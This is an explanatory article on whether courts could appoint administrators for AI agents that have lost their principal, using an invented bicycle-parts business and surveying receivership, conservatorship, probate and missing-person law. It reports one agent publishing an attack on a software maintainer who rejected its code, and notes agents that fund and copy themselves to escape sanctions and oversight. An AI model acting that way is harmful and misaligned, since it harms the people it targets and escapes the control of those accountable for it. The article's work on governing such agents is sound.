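# Court-appointed administrators for AI agents that have lost their principal

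## When an AI agent's principal is gone, and whom courts appoint

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose instructions it follows. For example, a shopkeeper's agent may reorder stock, and an airline's may answer complaints and issue refunds. If the principal dies, falls ill, goes bankrupt or disappears, the agent may keep buying, selling and making promises in the principal's name, even though the principal can no longer keep them.

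Courts have long appointed neutral people to take temporary charge of a business or property when its owner can no longer manage it. "Administrator" here means any such person, whatever their legal title, although lawyers also use the word more narrowly, such as for someone who settles the estate of a person who died without a will. Whether an administrator could also direct the owner's AI agent is a newer question. Legislators wrote most of the relevant law for people, firms and property, so any answer has to combine existing rules with proposals.

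In an invented example, Dana runs a one-person business selling bicycle parts, and an AI agent does nearly all of the daily work. The agent takes about 150 outward actions a day, which are actions that reach someone outside the business, such as a message to a customer, a price change or an order to a supplier. The business has $60,000 in the bank. Customers have prepaid $12,000 for 40 orders, which are in stock and would cost $800 to ship. The agent also has $45,000 of orders outstanding with suppliers. Computing costs $900 a month, and Dana has paid for the next 21 days. In variant A, Dana dies; in variant B, a stroke leaves her incapacitated; and in variant C, her company fails.

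### How an agent goes on acting

An agent is essentially a script that calls a language model over and over. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, a 2026 essay by Pearson and a co-author, describes this as a "while loop." Unless somebody has built in a check, nothing in the loop depends on the principal being alive. The loop needs access to other systems, something to start it, a computer to run on and a way to pay for that computer, all of which can outlast the principal.

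An agent's access usually comes from stored credentials. NHIMG's *Ghost agents expose a runtime governance gap in AI identity* describes agents that keep running after the employee who made them has left, because each one signs in with its own API key (a secret code that one program presents to another), service account or access token. Closing the departed person's account leaves those credentials valid. Similarly, a provider that froze Dana's personal login might not disable the keys her agent uses.

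Scheduled tasks then keep giving the agent work. OpenClaw is an open-source agent program that people can run on their own machines. It takes a goal through an ordinary messaging app and, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees*, pursues it around the clock without further prompting. Such an agent can keep running while its computing is prepaid. At 150 outward actions a day, Dana's agent could take 3,150 before the 21 days ran out and its host, the company whose computers it runs on, had reason to ask about payment.

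Access to a payment account removes even that limit. If the agent can pay the host from the business's bank account, $60,000 would cover the computing bill for more than five years, provided nothing else drew on the money. Some agents on blockchains already hold funds in their own wallets. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) is mostly deliberate fiction, built around an imagined technical standard dated 2035, but it cites a real project, Spore.fun, launched in 2024. Spore.fun's agents issue digital tokens to pay for their own running and create successor agents. According to the paper, such an agent cannot die. It can only run out of money, and anyone who tops up its wallet later can restart it.

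Dana has no manager, but in a large organisation somebody else can take over responsibility for an agent, which partly solves these problems. In Microsoft's system for managing agent identities, each agent has a human sponsor, and when the sponsor leaves, responsibility passes automatically to the sponsor's manager. But unless the company has set up notifications, nobody tells the manager, and the agent keeps whatever permissions it had.

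### How agents lose their principals

An orphaned agent is one that can still act although no one with authority over it is present and able to direct it. Security firms use the term differently. Obsidian Security calls an agent orphaned when it keeps running after its creator's or owner's account is gone, which includes every agent left behind by an employee who resigned. In most of these cases the employer still exists, controls the accounts and can issue new instructions, so the agent has a principal in the legal sense and a court has no reason to intervene.

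Death and incapacity are the most obvious ways to lose a principal. If Dana has a stroke rather than dies, she still owns the business and may return to it. A principal can also disappear, and months or years may pass before a court will treat a missing person as dead. An insolvent company still exists, but its managers can lose control of its property. Dissolution ends the company as a legal person, so nobody can give instructions in its name. Hu and Fangting add two losses specific to blockchains. An owner may lose the only key that controls the agent, or the principal may be a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that runs shared funds by online vote, whose members stop voting.

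Finally, the principal may be alive but unknown. This comes close to what Pearson calls an "untethered" agent, one whose actions nobody can in practice trace to a legally accountable person or institution. Her examples include a creator who dies or disappears, a creator in a country beyond the reach of ordinary law, a shell company with no assets to pay claims, and a chain of sub-agents too long to trace back to its start.

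An agent can be orphaned, untethered or both. Dana's agent is orphaned when she dies, but its invoices still show whose business it serves. An agent that a hidden operator directs every day through a shell company is untethered, even though it has a principal. The difference matters for court appointments because a judge can only make an order about a person, property or business within the court's reach. Orphaned agents will often meet that condition, but untethered ones often will not.

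The best-documented case of an agent with an unknown operator is "MJ Rathbun", an OpenClaw agent that offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected the change, and the agent published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. According to Shambaugh's analysis of its public activity, in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. It then kept submitting code to other projects. Nobody claimed the agent, so Shambaugh asked everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs, and to prove it by posting a unique key from one of the agent's accounts.

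The operator came forward anonymously a few days later. According to a follow-up post on The Shamblog, the operator had set the agent up on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and had switched it between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. The agent managed its own scheduled reminders, and the operator mostly sent it replies of five to ten words. The agent stayed online for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and its activity on GitHub, the code-sharing site, stopped. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reported that the operator had deleted the virtual machine and the server.

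Strictly speaking, MJ Rathbun never lost its principal, because someone controlled it throughout, but outsiders could not tell. Even after the operator's statement, Shambaugh put the chance that the agent had written the attack on its own at only 75%, with 20% for an operator who directed it and 5% for a human posing as an AI. No court was involved, and the outcome depended on whether one anonymous person was willing to shut the agent down. If that person had died that week, appeals to them would have gone unanswered, and the agent might have kept running until it lost its credentials or computing power.

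### What an agent is in present law

Legal systems generally distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) found in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that AI systems count as objects everywhere the law has ruled on the matter. When an object causes something with legal consequences, courts look for a subject to attribute it to. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that existing doctrines of agency, employment and contract already do this for AI agents by attributing their actions to identifiable human principals.

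US statutes follow the same pattern. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract does not fail merely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that this wording leaves judges to decide when attribution is appropriate. A recent California law bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Both rules presuppose a person to bind or sue, and an orphaned agent may not have one.

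Since an agent is not a person, it cannot own anything either. (Pearson mentions a contested argument that a company with no human members could get around this.) The $60,000 therefore belongs to Dana or her company, even if the agent can spend it freely. "Dana's agent" consists of files of instructions and memory, a rented server, a set of credentials, and a contract with the developer of the underlying model. An administrator would take over these files and contract rights, some of which may be hard to transfer.

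Courts can act on an object whose owner is absent. In an action *in rem*, meaning against a thing, a court can decide who is entitled to property without first finding the owner. Alexander and colleagues give the example of *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) and stress that nobody held the wine responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes how maritime courts arrest a ship and sell it to pay claims when its owner does not appear. These procedures settle who gets the property or the proceeds, but they do not by themselves provide someone to answer Dana's customers. Courts appoint managers for that.

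### Receivers, conservators and personal representatives

A receiver takes control of property, typically a business, its assets or real estate, while litigation over it is under way. *Receiverships* (Hogan and Pezold, 2021) describes the remedy as provisional and the receiver as a neutral fiduciary, someone legally bound to act loyally and carefully for others and not for personal gain. According to DailyDAC, a publication on insolvency, the receiver temporarily replaces the owners or managers and makes real-time decisions about contracts, staff and money. For example, *Judge Appoints Receiver For Crypto Co. Over $328M Scheme* (Bolado, 2026) reports that a Florida judge appointed a receiver for the cryptocurrency company Goliath Ventures in March 2026, the week after its chief executive was arrested. The receiver reports to the judge, who ends the role by an order of discharge when the property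 no longer needs a caretaker. A receiver could serve in variant C. If the company went into bankruptcy, a bankruptcy trustee, who takes over a debtor's property for the benefit of creditors, could serve instead.

When an adult loses capacity, much US law divides the work between a guardian, who makes personal decisions such as those about medical care, and a conservator, who manages money and property. Titles vary, and California uses "conservator" for both. A court must first find that the person cannot manage alone. In variant B, Dana would still own the business, but a conservator would make her business decisions and would have to act for her benefit. Conservators usually file an inventory at the start and accounts at intervals, and the court can remove one who does the job badly. The role ends when Dana recovers or dies, or when the court decides that she no longer needs a conservator.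 In England and Wales, the Court of Protection appoints a deputy for the same purpose, and an official called the Public Guardian supervises the deputy.

A personal representative settles a dead person's estate by collecting the property, paying the debts and distributing what is left. If the will names the representative, that person is called an executor. Otherwise the court appoints someone, often a spouse or an adult child. In variant A, then, the representative might well be one of Dana's heirs, and would be neutral only in owing duties to everyone with a claim on the estate. Supervision tends to be lighter than for a conservator. In many US states the representative can do most things without asking the court, and a judge looks closely only if an heir or creditor objects. The work ends when the representative has distributed the estate and accounted for it. Under English law, by contrast,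 an executor's authority comes from the will itself, and the court's grant of probate proves it.

### The administrator as temporary principal

The proposal is to let such a person stand in as the agent's principal until the owner returns, an heir or buyer takes over, or the business closes. A court would appoint the administrator over Dana's business or estate in the usual way, but the order would mention the agent expressly. The administrator would then gain access to it, replace Dana's standing instructions with narrower ones, read its reports, approve or refuse its larger actions, and switch it off if that served the estate better. (A guardian for the agent itself, as though the software were the ward, is a different idea.)

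Part of this needs no new law. If an agent is property, an administrator who runs Dana's business with it is arguably in much the same position as one who uses her delivery van, and what the agent does on the administrator's instructions counts as the administrator's own act. The handover is the new part. In an order aimed at the agent, a court would tell the host, the developer and the bank whose instructions now count. The order could also cover the period in which the agent is still acting on instructions from someone who is gone. It is uncertain how far existing powers over property and accounts cover that handover, and courts have had little occasion to decide.

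As of early December 2026, no court is publicly known to have appointed someone to take charge of an AI agent itself. Such an appointment may have gone unnoticed, because trial-court orders are hard to search and some are sealed. The closest known orders concern the businesses and funds around the software. In February 2024, for example, the High Court of the British Virgin Islands ordered the appointment of interim receivers in a case against Hector DAO, a failed cryptocurrency venture (OffshoreAlert, *Hector Enterprise Inc. v. Hector DAO et al*, 2024).

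History offers some support for appointing administrators. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan of George Mason University's Mercatus Center argues that nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. Her examples include Roman associations, corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. Some AI agents have no such officeholder. A court-appointed administrator would fill that role without giving the agent any new legal status.

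Leibo and colleagues argue that arrangements relying on a human sponsor, such as an owner or guardian, collapse when no such person can be found. They would give the "orphan" AI some default legal status of its own so that there is always something to sanction. Their objection is strongest for untethered agents and much weaker for Dana's, because a court can appoint a sponsor rather than find an existing one, and her business has a name, a bank account and creditors who would notice her absence. Hu and Fangting's fiction raises a harder problem. In it, a dead man's child has the death certificate, the will and a court order, but no address at which to serve them. An appointment works only if someone who can control the agent, such as a host or a bank, will act on it.

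An alternative is to end the agent's authority altogether. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal register that ties each AI agent to one or more identified legal persons, together with a "legal kill switch" for revoking its authority. Revocation would protect suppliers and customers from new promises that nobody can keep, but the 40 customers who have already paid Dana would still need somebody to ship their orders.

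## Choosing the kind of appointment

Going to court takes time and money, so the first step is to check whether anyone already has authority over the absent principal's affairs. Often someone does, since a will usually names an executor and a trust document usually names a successor trustee. If a company has two members and one dies, the other can normally keep running it. Any of these people could direct the agent or switch it off without asking a judge to appoint someone new, although in most US states an executor still needs the probate court's approval before acting.

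For incapacity, the usual equivalent is a power of attorney, a document in which one person authorises another to act for them. Under an older uniform act in the US, this power lapsed when its maker lost capacity, unless the document provided otherwise. The current uniform act reversed that presumption. Under the version in the West Virginia Legislature's *Power of attorney is durable*, the power continues through incapacity unless the document expressly ends it then. The maker's death still ends the power under Utah Code's *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority* (2019), as does the holder's death, incapacity or resignation if the document names no replacement. If Dana had given her brother a power of attorney, he could probably take over after her stroke, but he would lose his authority when she died.

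The Mississippi Legislature's *MS HB468* (2013), a bill that reproduces the uniform act's wording, excludes delegations of voting or management rights in an entity. Dana's brother might therefore have clear authority over her personal bank account but much weaker authority over a company that owns the agent. A later conservatorship would not necessarily settle who instructs the agent, because the drafters also dropped an older presumption that a court-appointed fiduciary could revoke an existing power. A judge who appoints a conservator for Dana should decide whether the conservator or her brother instructs the agent.

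The deployment contract, under which the host runs the agent, could also name a fallback person whose instructions the host will accept if Dana cannot be reached. This would give that person access to the agent, but not the legal authority to act for Dana. If the contract names her brother, for example, he is still not entitled to spend money that belongs to her estate after her death. A contractual fallback works best when the person named is also the executor or holds a power of attorney.

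### Matching the cause to the route

If nobody has authority, or the person who has it refuses to act, the available appointment depends largely on why the principal is absent. Most of the table below describes US law. The row on missing people follows the *Guardianship (Missing Persons) Act 2017*, which applies in England and Wales. The row on abandoned corporations follows section 226 of title 8 of the Delaware Code, and the row on companies without members follows a uniform act adopted by Wisconsin and a number of other states.

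| Why the principal is absent | Appointment | What the administrator does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Personal representative | Collects the property, pays debts and distributes the rest | Covers what the dead person owned, which may be shares in a company rather than the agent |
| Incapacity | Conservator (deputy in England and Wales) | Manages the person's property for their benefit | The court must first find that the person cannot manage alone |
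| Disappearance (England and Wales) | Guardian of a missing person's affairs | Exercises some or all of the person's property and financial rights | Usually available only after 90 days; at most four years per order |
| Insolvency | Bankruptcy trustee or receiver | Takes over the property, mainly for creditors | Creditors' interests come before the owner's |
| Abandoned corporation (Delaware) | Custodian, or receiver if the corporation is insolvent | Winds up the corporation | Cannot revive the business |
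| Limited liability company with no members | The last member's legal representative or, failing that, a person the court appoints | Winds up the company, and may keep it running for a reasonable time | Applies after 90 days without a member; states vary |
| Trust with no trustee | Successor trustee, appointed by the court if necessary | Manages the trust property under the trust's terms | Covers only property in the trust |

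The English law on missing people is especially relevant because it deals with an owner who may come back at any time. Before it came into force in July 2019, relatives often had no way to manage a missing person's money. The *Guardianship Overview* (2020) from the British charity Missing People lists insolvency, repossessed homes and money wasted on automated payments that nobody could stop among the consequences. Its *Guardianship Act Review Report* (2025) specifically mentions direct debits and standing orders. An agent that reorders stock is like a standing order, but more troublesome because it can also find new things to buy.

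A person counts as missing if they are absent from their home and usual activities and nobody knows where they are precisely enough to ask them for decisions about their property. The definition also covers people who cannot make or communicate those decisions for some other reason beyond their control, such as hostages. It excludes someone whose whereabouts are known but who is ill or lacks capacity, because the Court of Protection handles those cases. The person must normally have been missing for the 90 days before the application. In that time an agent like Dana's could take 13,500 outward actions. The court may appoint a guardian earlier, but only over affairs that need urgent decisions. For example, a judge could put a guardian in charge of the accounts the agent spends from and leave the owner's house for a later hearing.

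The guardian is legally the missing person's agent and must act in what they reasonably believe to be that person's best interests. They can recover money, pay debts and sell property if the order gives them those powers, and the court can direct them how to act in a particular case. The order ends automatically if the missing person dies or a court declares them presumed dead. The guardian is therefore close to a temporary principal for the AI agent. The main weakness is that the guardian's authority covers only the missing person's own property. If a company owns the AI agent, the guardian would probably have to act through the missing person's shares, for instance by voting them to appoint a new director. Many US states handle disappearances through conservatorship instead.

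A corporation can also lose its managers while continuing to exist. In Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, a stockholder may ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to appoint a custodian if the corporation has abandoned its business and failed within a reasonable time to dissolve or distribute its assets. That custodian's task is to end the business. The same section of Delaware law also covers deadlocks among directors or stockholders, in which the custodian normally keeps the business going.

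Vice Chancellor Laster decided *In re Forum Mobile, Inc.* on the basis of that difference in 2022. A firm called Synergy asked the court to make its president custodian of a defunct company whose shares still traded. Synergy planned to revive the company and merge a private business into it, giving that business access to the stock market without a formal public offering. Laster refused because a custodian appointed after abandonment may only wind the company up. Such a custodian could presumably use the company's AI agent to ship paid orders and collect debts, but not to rebuild the business.

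An orphaned agent could make abandonment hard to establish, because it may still take orders every day after the directors have gone. Section 226 contains no definition that would settle whether such a corporation has abandoned its business. A judge might look for people making decisions rather than for transactions. But if the judge found that the business was still active, the two deadlock grounds would not apply, since both presuppose people who disagree. If the corporation is insolvent, a receiver may be available under a different section. According to *Demand for Appointment of a Custodian or Receiver of a Corporation*, a guide by the law firm Fox Rothschild, Delaware courts generally appoint receivers of insolvent corporations under section 291, which is broader.

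Many small businesses are limited liability companies (LLCs), whose owners are called members. Under the uniform act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member, unless the people entitled to most of its distributions agree to admit one and that person joins in time. A dissolved LLC continues to exist while it pays its debts, settles its affairs and distributes what remains. The last member's legal representative, such as an executor, may take charge of this work with the powers of a sole manager. If the representative declines, the holders of most of the distribution rights can choose someone else. One of those holders can ask a court to appoint a person only if nobody takes on the work within a reasonable time.

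State law varies on the 90-day rule. KEYTLaw, a law firm, reproduces a California provision under which a sole member's status may pass to heirs when the member dies. The uniform act's rule is a default that an LLC's operating agreement can replace. A member who has merely disappeared is still a member, so the 90 days do not start.

### The agent as an asset

Every appointment in the table concerns the affairs of a person, a firm or a trust. None gives the administrator authority over an AI agent as such, so an administrator appointed under existing law can deal with the agent only as property.

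For most orphaned agents that should be enough, because whoever takes over Dana's files and credentials can rewrite the agent's instructions or cancel its keys. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give a technical reason to expect this kind of control to work. An AI agent can complete a purchase only if the seller's system accepts the request, usually through an application programming interface (API), a defined channel between programs. They are writing about ordinary online commerce, but an administrator who controls the credentials for those channels can likewise limit what the agent does without relying on the model to follow instructions.

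Outsiders may fare less well, because the administrator owes duties to the estate or, in a conservatorship, to Dana, and may switch the agent off even if suppliers have come to depend on its orders. The administrator also gets only the rights the principal had. If the host's terms end the contract when the customer dies, the estate may be left with instruction files but no system to run them on.

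The approach also requires an estate. If nobody knows who owns the agent, a court has no person or firm whose affairs it can hand to an administrator.

### The agent as an arrested ship

Courts can arrest and sell a ship in its owner's absence, and they might be able to do something similar with an AI agent. According to Leibo and colleagues, the procedure developed because ships can do immense harm while their owners may be in uncooperative countries or hidden behind shell companies. They suggest that a court could seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its core software.

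Ship arrest does not currently extend to software, so the proposal would need new law. US trademark law provides a partial precedent, since it sometimes allows a trademark owner to sue an internet domain name when the registrant is beyond the court's reach.

The comparison holds best for money. A custodian can freeze a balance at a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange, and the money can go towards claims. The comparison is weaker for software, because anyone with a copy of an agent's files can start it again on another server, whereas an arrested ship cannot leave port. Leibo and colleagues note that an agent under sanction could clone itself and obtain fresh credentials, much as people sometimes escape a company's debts by starting a new company. Their possible remedies include checks by the companies that supply the underlying models, and a register of agents, which would let a court seize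 an agent's registered title to operate.

Arrest also has a narrower purpose than administration. Whoever looks after an arrested ship keeps it safe until the court decides its fate, and does not normally use it to carry cargo. Applied to an AI agent, the procedure could stop further harm and preserve funds and records, but nobody would have a mandate to send out Dana's 40 orders. The procedure does not require the agent to be a legal person. US courts have used the same kind of action against casks of wine, although Leibo and colleagues describe ship arrest as personifying the vessel. A legislature could adopt the procedure for software without changing software's legal status.

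### The agent as a ward

Appointing a guardian for the agent itself would require neither an owner nor an estate. Leibo and colleagues contrast a guardian, who manages a ward's affairs and owes it loyalty, with an owner, who may transfer, modify or destroy an asset at will. On this model the agent would be a limited person, and the guardian would deal with the legal system on its behalf. Leibo and colleagues doubt that guardianship is sufficient, but their paper contains most of what a supporter would need to argue for it.

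The argument for a guardian starts from the premise that some agents will keep acting after everyone responsible for them has gone, which is hard to dispute. The second premise is that people who deal with such an agent need somebody to notify, negotiate with and, if necessary, sue. This is also true, but it supports appointing any kind of administrator, not a guardian in particular.

The supporter then points to the companies, rivers and other nonhuman legal persons that already act through human representatives. These examples show that the arrangement is possible, but not that a judge could create it for an AI agent without legislation. New Zealand's Parliament, for instance, had to pass an act to make the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017.

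The final premise sets guardianship apart from the other kinds of appointment. A guardian's duty is owed to the ward, so it does not lapse when the owner dies or disappears. If that premise holds, a court could appoint a guardian even for an agent that nobody owns.

A court must be able to say what a guardian's duty to a ward requires. An English guardian of a missing person's affairs must act in that person's best interests, and a court can order the guardian to pay compensation for failing to. A judge can apply this test to Dana because she has a family, plans and a livelihood, but it is much harder to say what would be in the interests of software that orders bicycle parts. Running the agent costs $900 a month, and it is not evidently better off running than switched off. If the guardian pursues the agent's assigned goal instead, the guardian is serving Dana's interests, which a conservator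 or personal representative can already protect.

A supporter might reply that companies have no interests in the ordinary sense either. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, distinguishes moral status (what we owe to an entity) from legal agency (its formal rights and duties). Companies have legal agency without moral status, and animals may have the reverse. A guardian could then serve a purpose fixed by law, much as directors serve a company, without considering the agent's welfare.

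This reply keeps the idea workable, but it requires somebody to write the purpose down, and a principal who vanished without warning will rarely have done so. The court would have to decide what the agent is for before it could judge whether the guardian was doing a good job. The guardian would then be much like a business manager with unusual instructions.

Leibo and colleagues object that a guardian may vanish too. A court can appoint a replacement, but under the English rules on missing people the guardian's death automatically revokes the order, so somebody has to notice and apply for a new one. The court can reduce that risk by appointing a trust corporation (an institution allowed to act as a trustee) instead of an individual, because an institution can fail but cannot die or fall ill.

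### Whether the agent needs to be a person

The default personhood that Leibo and colleagues propose for orphaned agents would be of little use without funds to pay a judgment against the agent. They suggest registered capital or insurance, by analogy with the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave owner could set aside for a slave to trade with and that capped the owner's liability. But a court could seize such a fund whether or not the agent was a legal person.

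Brensing would use company law to provide both the fund and the legal status. The AI system would operate through a restricted-purpose company under a human-controlled holding company. The human side would keep ultimate liability, and the arrangement would be reversible. A pilot using limited companies in the European Union is under development. The plan would help administrators in practice, because a company has its own name, register entry and property. But it would not prevent orphaning. If the people behind the holding company died or disappeared, they would leave a company without owners or managers, and a court would again have to rely on the rules for abandoned companies and companies without members.

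Desai and Riedl reject the idea that AI agents should be legal persons. They argue that legal agency rests on mutual consent, and software cannot consent to anything. The law also relies on the threat of liability to deter misconduct by human agents, and software does not worry about being sued. They conclude that AI agents are tools, and that the person or firm using them should remain answerable. Legal personhood could weaken that accountability by shielding users from liability. Their example is Air Canada, which tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot's wrong answer about a discount by suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024.

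Desai and Riedl have the stronger argument when the agent's principal is known. Dana's customers need somebody with authority over her money and stock, and making the agent a legal person would give them a second defendant with no assets. Personhood could also become a liability shield, because heirs might blame the agent for orders they do not want to pay for.

Their argument is less complete when nobody can find the user, since a tool without a user leaves no one to hold responsible. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that settles disputes between other AIs and remains in use long after its owner has gone. Its users might want it to continue, but no estate would have a duty to maintain it for them. A legislature might reasonably create a public office to oversee such an agent. Like guardianship, the office would not depend on an owner, but it would exist for the agent's users, and the agent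 would not have to be a ward or a person.

### Dana's agent, and an agent whose owner is unknown

In variant A, Dana dies, and any power of attorney ends with her. If she traded in her own name, her personal representative takes over the agent along with the stock and the bank account, and no separate appointment is needed. If an LLC owned the business, the representative controls Dana's economic rights in the company but does not automatically become its manager. Under the uniform act, the representative has 90 days to consent to admitting a new member, perhaps an heir. Otherwise the company dissolves and the representative may wind it up, which would include shipping the 40 prepaid orders. Waiting the full 90 days would be a mistake because the agent's prepaid computing runs out after 21.

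In variant B, Dana has a stroke. If she has signed a power of attorney that covers the business, its holder can act. If not, a conservator is the suitable appointment. But in some states that have adopted the uniform act, appointing a general conservator for a member of a member-managed LLC ends that person's membership. If Dana is the only member, the order meant to protect her business could start the 90-day period that leads to its dissolution. The petitioner should check the state's act and the operating agreement first, and might ask for a more limited order.

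In variant C, the choice depends on whether the company is insolvent. Dana's business is solvent on the figures given, since $14,200 of its $60,000 would remain after paying $45,000 to suppliers and $800 for shipping. A failed company must therefore have other debts, such as a bank loan. If it has entered bankruptcy, the trustee takes control of its property, including the agent. Outside bankruptcy, a creditor would normally seek a receivership. A custodian for an abandoned corporation would make sense only if Dana had abandoned a Delaware corporation and a stockholder wanted it wound up.

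None of these routes works for an agent whose owner is unknown. A court cannot find that an unidentified person has died or lost capacity, and the English law on missing people requires a link between the particular missing person, or their spouse, and England and Wales. The petitioner has to look for property instead, such as a server, a bank balance or a wallet that an exchange controls. English courts freeze assets held by "persons unknown" in some cryptocurrency fraud cases, and a court with power over the assets could appoint a receiver to preserve them while the search for the owner continues. If the owner is found, or proves to be dead or bankrupt, the petitioner can switch to the matching route in the table.

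Sometimes even that would be excessive. Suppose the operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software maintainer in February 2026, had never come forward. The agent's most visible connection to the outside world was its GitHub account. If GitHub's terms allowed it to suspend the account, doing so would have stopped the submissions there without a receiver. An appointment becomes worth its cost when the agent also holds money, has obligations to other people or can move to another platform.

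## Who can petition and who can serve

Before a court can appoint an administrator for an agent that has lost its principal, someone with standing, the legal right to ask, must file a petition. Each kind of appointment has its own rules on standing. Legislators wrote these rules with debts, shares and family ties in mind, so the rules leave out some of the people most likely to notice an orphaned agent.

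### Who may petition now

In Delaware, "any creditor or stockholder" can ask a court to appoint a receiver for an insolvent corporation, under section 291 in Delaware Code's *Insolvency; Receivers and Trustees*. Only a stockholder can use the rule on abandoned corporations, so a supplier cannot ask for a custodian when a company is deserted but solvent. Once a corporation has dissolved, creditors, stockholders, directors and "any other person who shows good cause" can apply for a receiver, under section 279 in Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*.

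That last phrase can help people with claims against a business that has formally ceased to exist. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Reinz Wisconsin Gasket, LLC* (2026), good cause was enough to justify a receiver with limited powers over a cancelled LLC that had allegedly avoided claims it knew about. But standing can also be disputed. *Chancery Mulls Receiver For Foundering Gaming Chat Co* (Montgomery, 2025) reports that a Delaware judge declined for the time being to appoint a receiver for a defunct predecessor of the gaming chat company TeamSpeak, and first ordered the parties to produce evidence on whether the stockholder was entitled to sue. An orphaned agent could keep trading during such an inquiry.

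Creditors can also force a business into bankruptcy. Under the federal Bankruptcy Code, three creditors must join the petition if the debtor has twelve or more, and one is enough if it has fewer. Their undisputed, unsecured claims must total at least $21,050, the figure in force since April 2025. Dana's 40 customers paid an average of $300 each, so they would fall $9,050 short even if all of them joined. A supplier with an unpaid invoice for $20,450 could reach the threshold with two customers who paid $300 each. Law360's *AI Healthcare Co. Pushed Into Ch. 7 Amid Ex-Exec Dispute* reports that a former executive and two contractors filed a petition against Survey Health, an AI health technology company. This route suits variant C, in which Dana's company fails. It would not work against her estate in variant A, because a dead person's estate cannot be a bankruptcy debtor.

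More people have standing when an adult loses capacity. A uniform act of 2017, which a few states have adopted, lets any "person interested in an adult's welfare" ask for a guardian. It also lets anyone who would be "adversely affected by lack of effective management" of the adult's property ask for a conservator. After Dana's stroke, that could include a customer waiting for a prepaid order. In England and Wales, close relatives and others with a sufficient interest, such as a business partner, can apply to become guardians of a missing person's affairs.

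For a dead person's estate, many states follow the Uniform Probate Code, which gives priority to the executor named in the will, then to the spouse and other heirs. A creditor can seek appointment as personal representative only 45 days after the death. Dana's agent could take 6,750 outward actions in that time if it paid for more computing after day 21. Some states also have public administrators, officials who settle estates when nobody else will.

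Public authorities can also start proceedings that lead to a receiver. Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its powers, and the court can then appoint a receiver to wind it up. Nonuse is not a ground for revocation during the corporation's first two years. Delaware Code's *Further remedy in Court of Chancery; appointment of receiver or trustee* (2012) also lets the attorney general seek a receiver after a company has failed to pay its franchise tax for a year. This ground would not be available if an agent kept paying the tax. At the federal level, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) obtains receivers in securities fraud cases and publishes a list of them. State attorneys general have also pursued AI companies, including the chatbot company Character.AI, but an agent that sells bicycle parts for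 a shopkeeper who has died is unlikely to be a priority for any of these offices.

### The people around Dana's agent

The table shows how these rules apply to the people who might notice that Dana has gone, assuming that her state follows the uniform acts and that any company she owns is a Delaware corporation.

| Person | Standing now | Where new law would help |
|---|---|---|
| Customer with a prepaid order | A creditor if the business fails to deliver; probably able to seek a conservator | A solvent company that nobody is running |
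| Supplier | A creditor once an invoice falls due; weaker with an order it has not yet filled | The same |
| Host | Little or none while Dana's payment is up to date | A right to ask a court whose instructions to follow |
| Developer | A creditor if it bills the business and the bill goes unpaid | The same right as the host |
| Relative | Can seek a conservator and, as an heir, open the estate | A company in which the relative has no shares |
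| Stranger whom the agent has harmed | Can claim against an estate; may show good cause if the company has dissolved | A principal who is unknown, or a claim that the principal's side disputes |

The host has the weakest claim to be allowed to petition, although it can do the most to stop the agent. It may be able to suspend the account under its own terms. But if two people each claim to now speak for Dana, the host has good reason to want a court to choose between them, and the rules on appointing administrators do not clearly let it petition.

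A legislature could close most of these gaps by borrowing the test for conservators, so that anyone adversely affected by an agent's lack of management could petition. The main objection is that a competitor could use such a rule to harass a rival whose owner was only on holiday. Bankruptcy law deals with a similar problem. If a court dismisses an involuntary petition, it can order the creditors who filed it to pay the debtor's costs, and any who filed in bad faith may also owe damages. A rule for agents would need a comparable penalty, and probably a requirement that petitioners try to contact the principal first.

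### Whether the agent could raise the alarm

An agent cannot petition, because every rule on standing refers to persons, and software is not a person. It could still alert someone who can. Suppose Dana normally approves large purchases within a day and has not answered for a week. The agent could stop making such purchases and message her brother or her lawyer, either of whom could find out what happened and go to court if necessary. In variant B, it might also contact adult protective services, the state agencies that investigate abuse and neglect of vulnerable adults. These agencies generally accept reports from the public, but none is known to have a procedure for reports from AI agents.

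The alert could prompt an inquiry, but it would be weaker as proof because Dana may simply have changed her email address, or an intruder may have sent the message through the agent's account. A log of unanswered requests would be better evidence. Someone at the host could certify its accuracy, and it would help to show when Dana stopped responding and what the agent did afterwards. A judge would still want a human witness or an official document to establish why she stopped responding.

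### What the petitioner must prove

Existing law requires proof about the principal or the company, and the agent matters mainly as part of the reason for acting. A petition involving an orphaned agent would need evidence of the following:

- why the principal is absent, such as a death certificate, a medical report or a record of attempts to find them;
- the connection between the principal and the agent, such as invoices, account records or a hosting contract;
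- what the agent is still doing, and what money it can reach;
- the lack of anyone else with authority who is willing to act;
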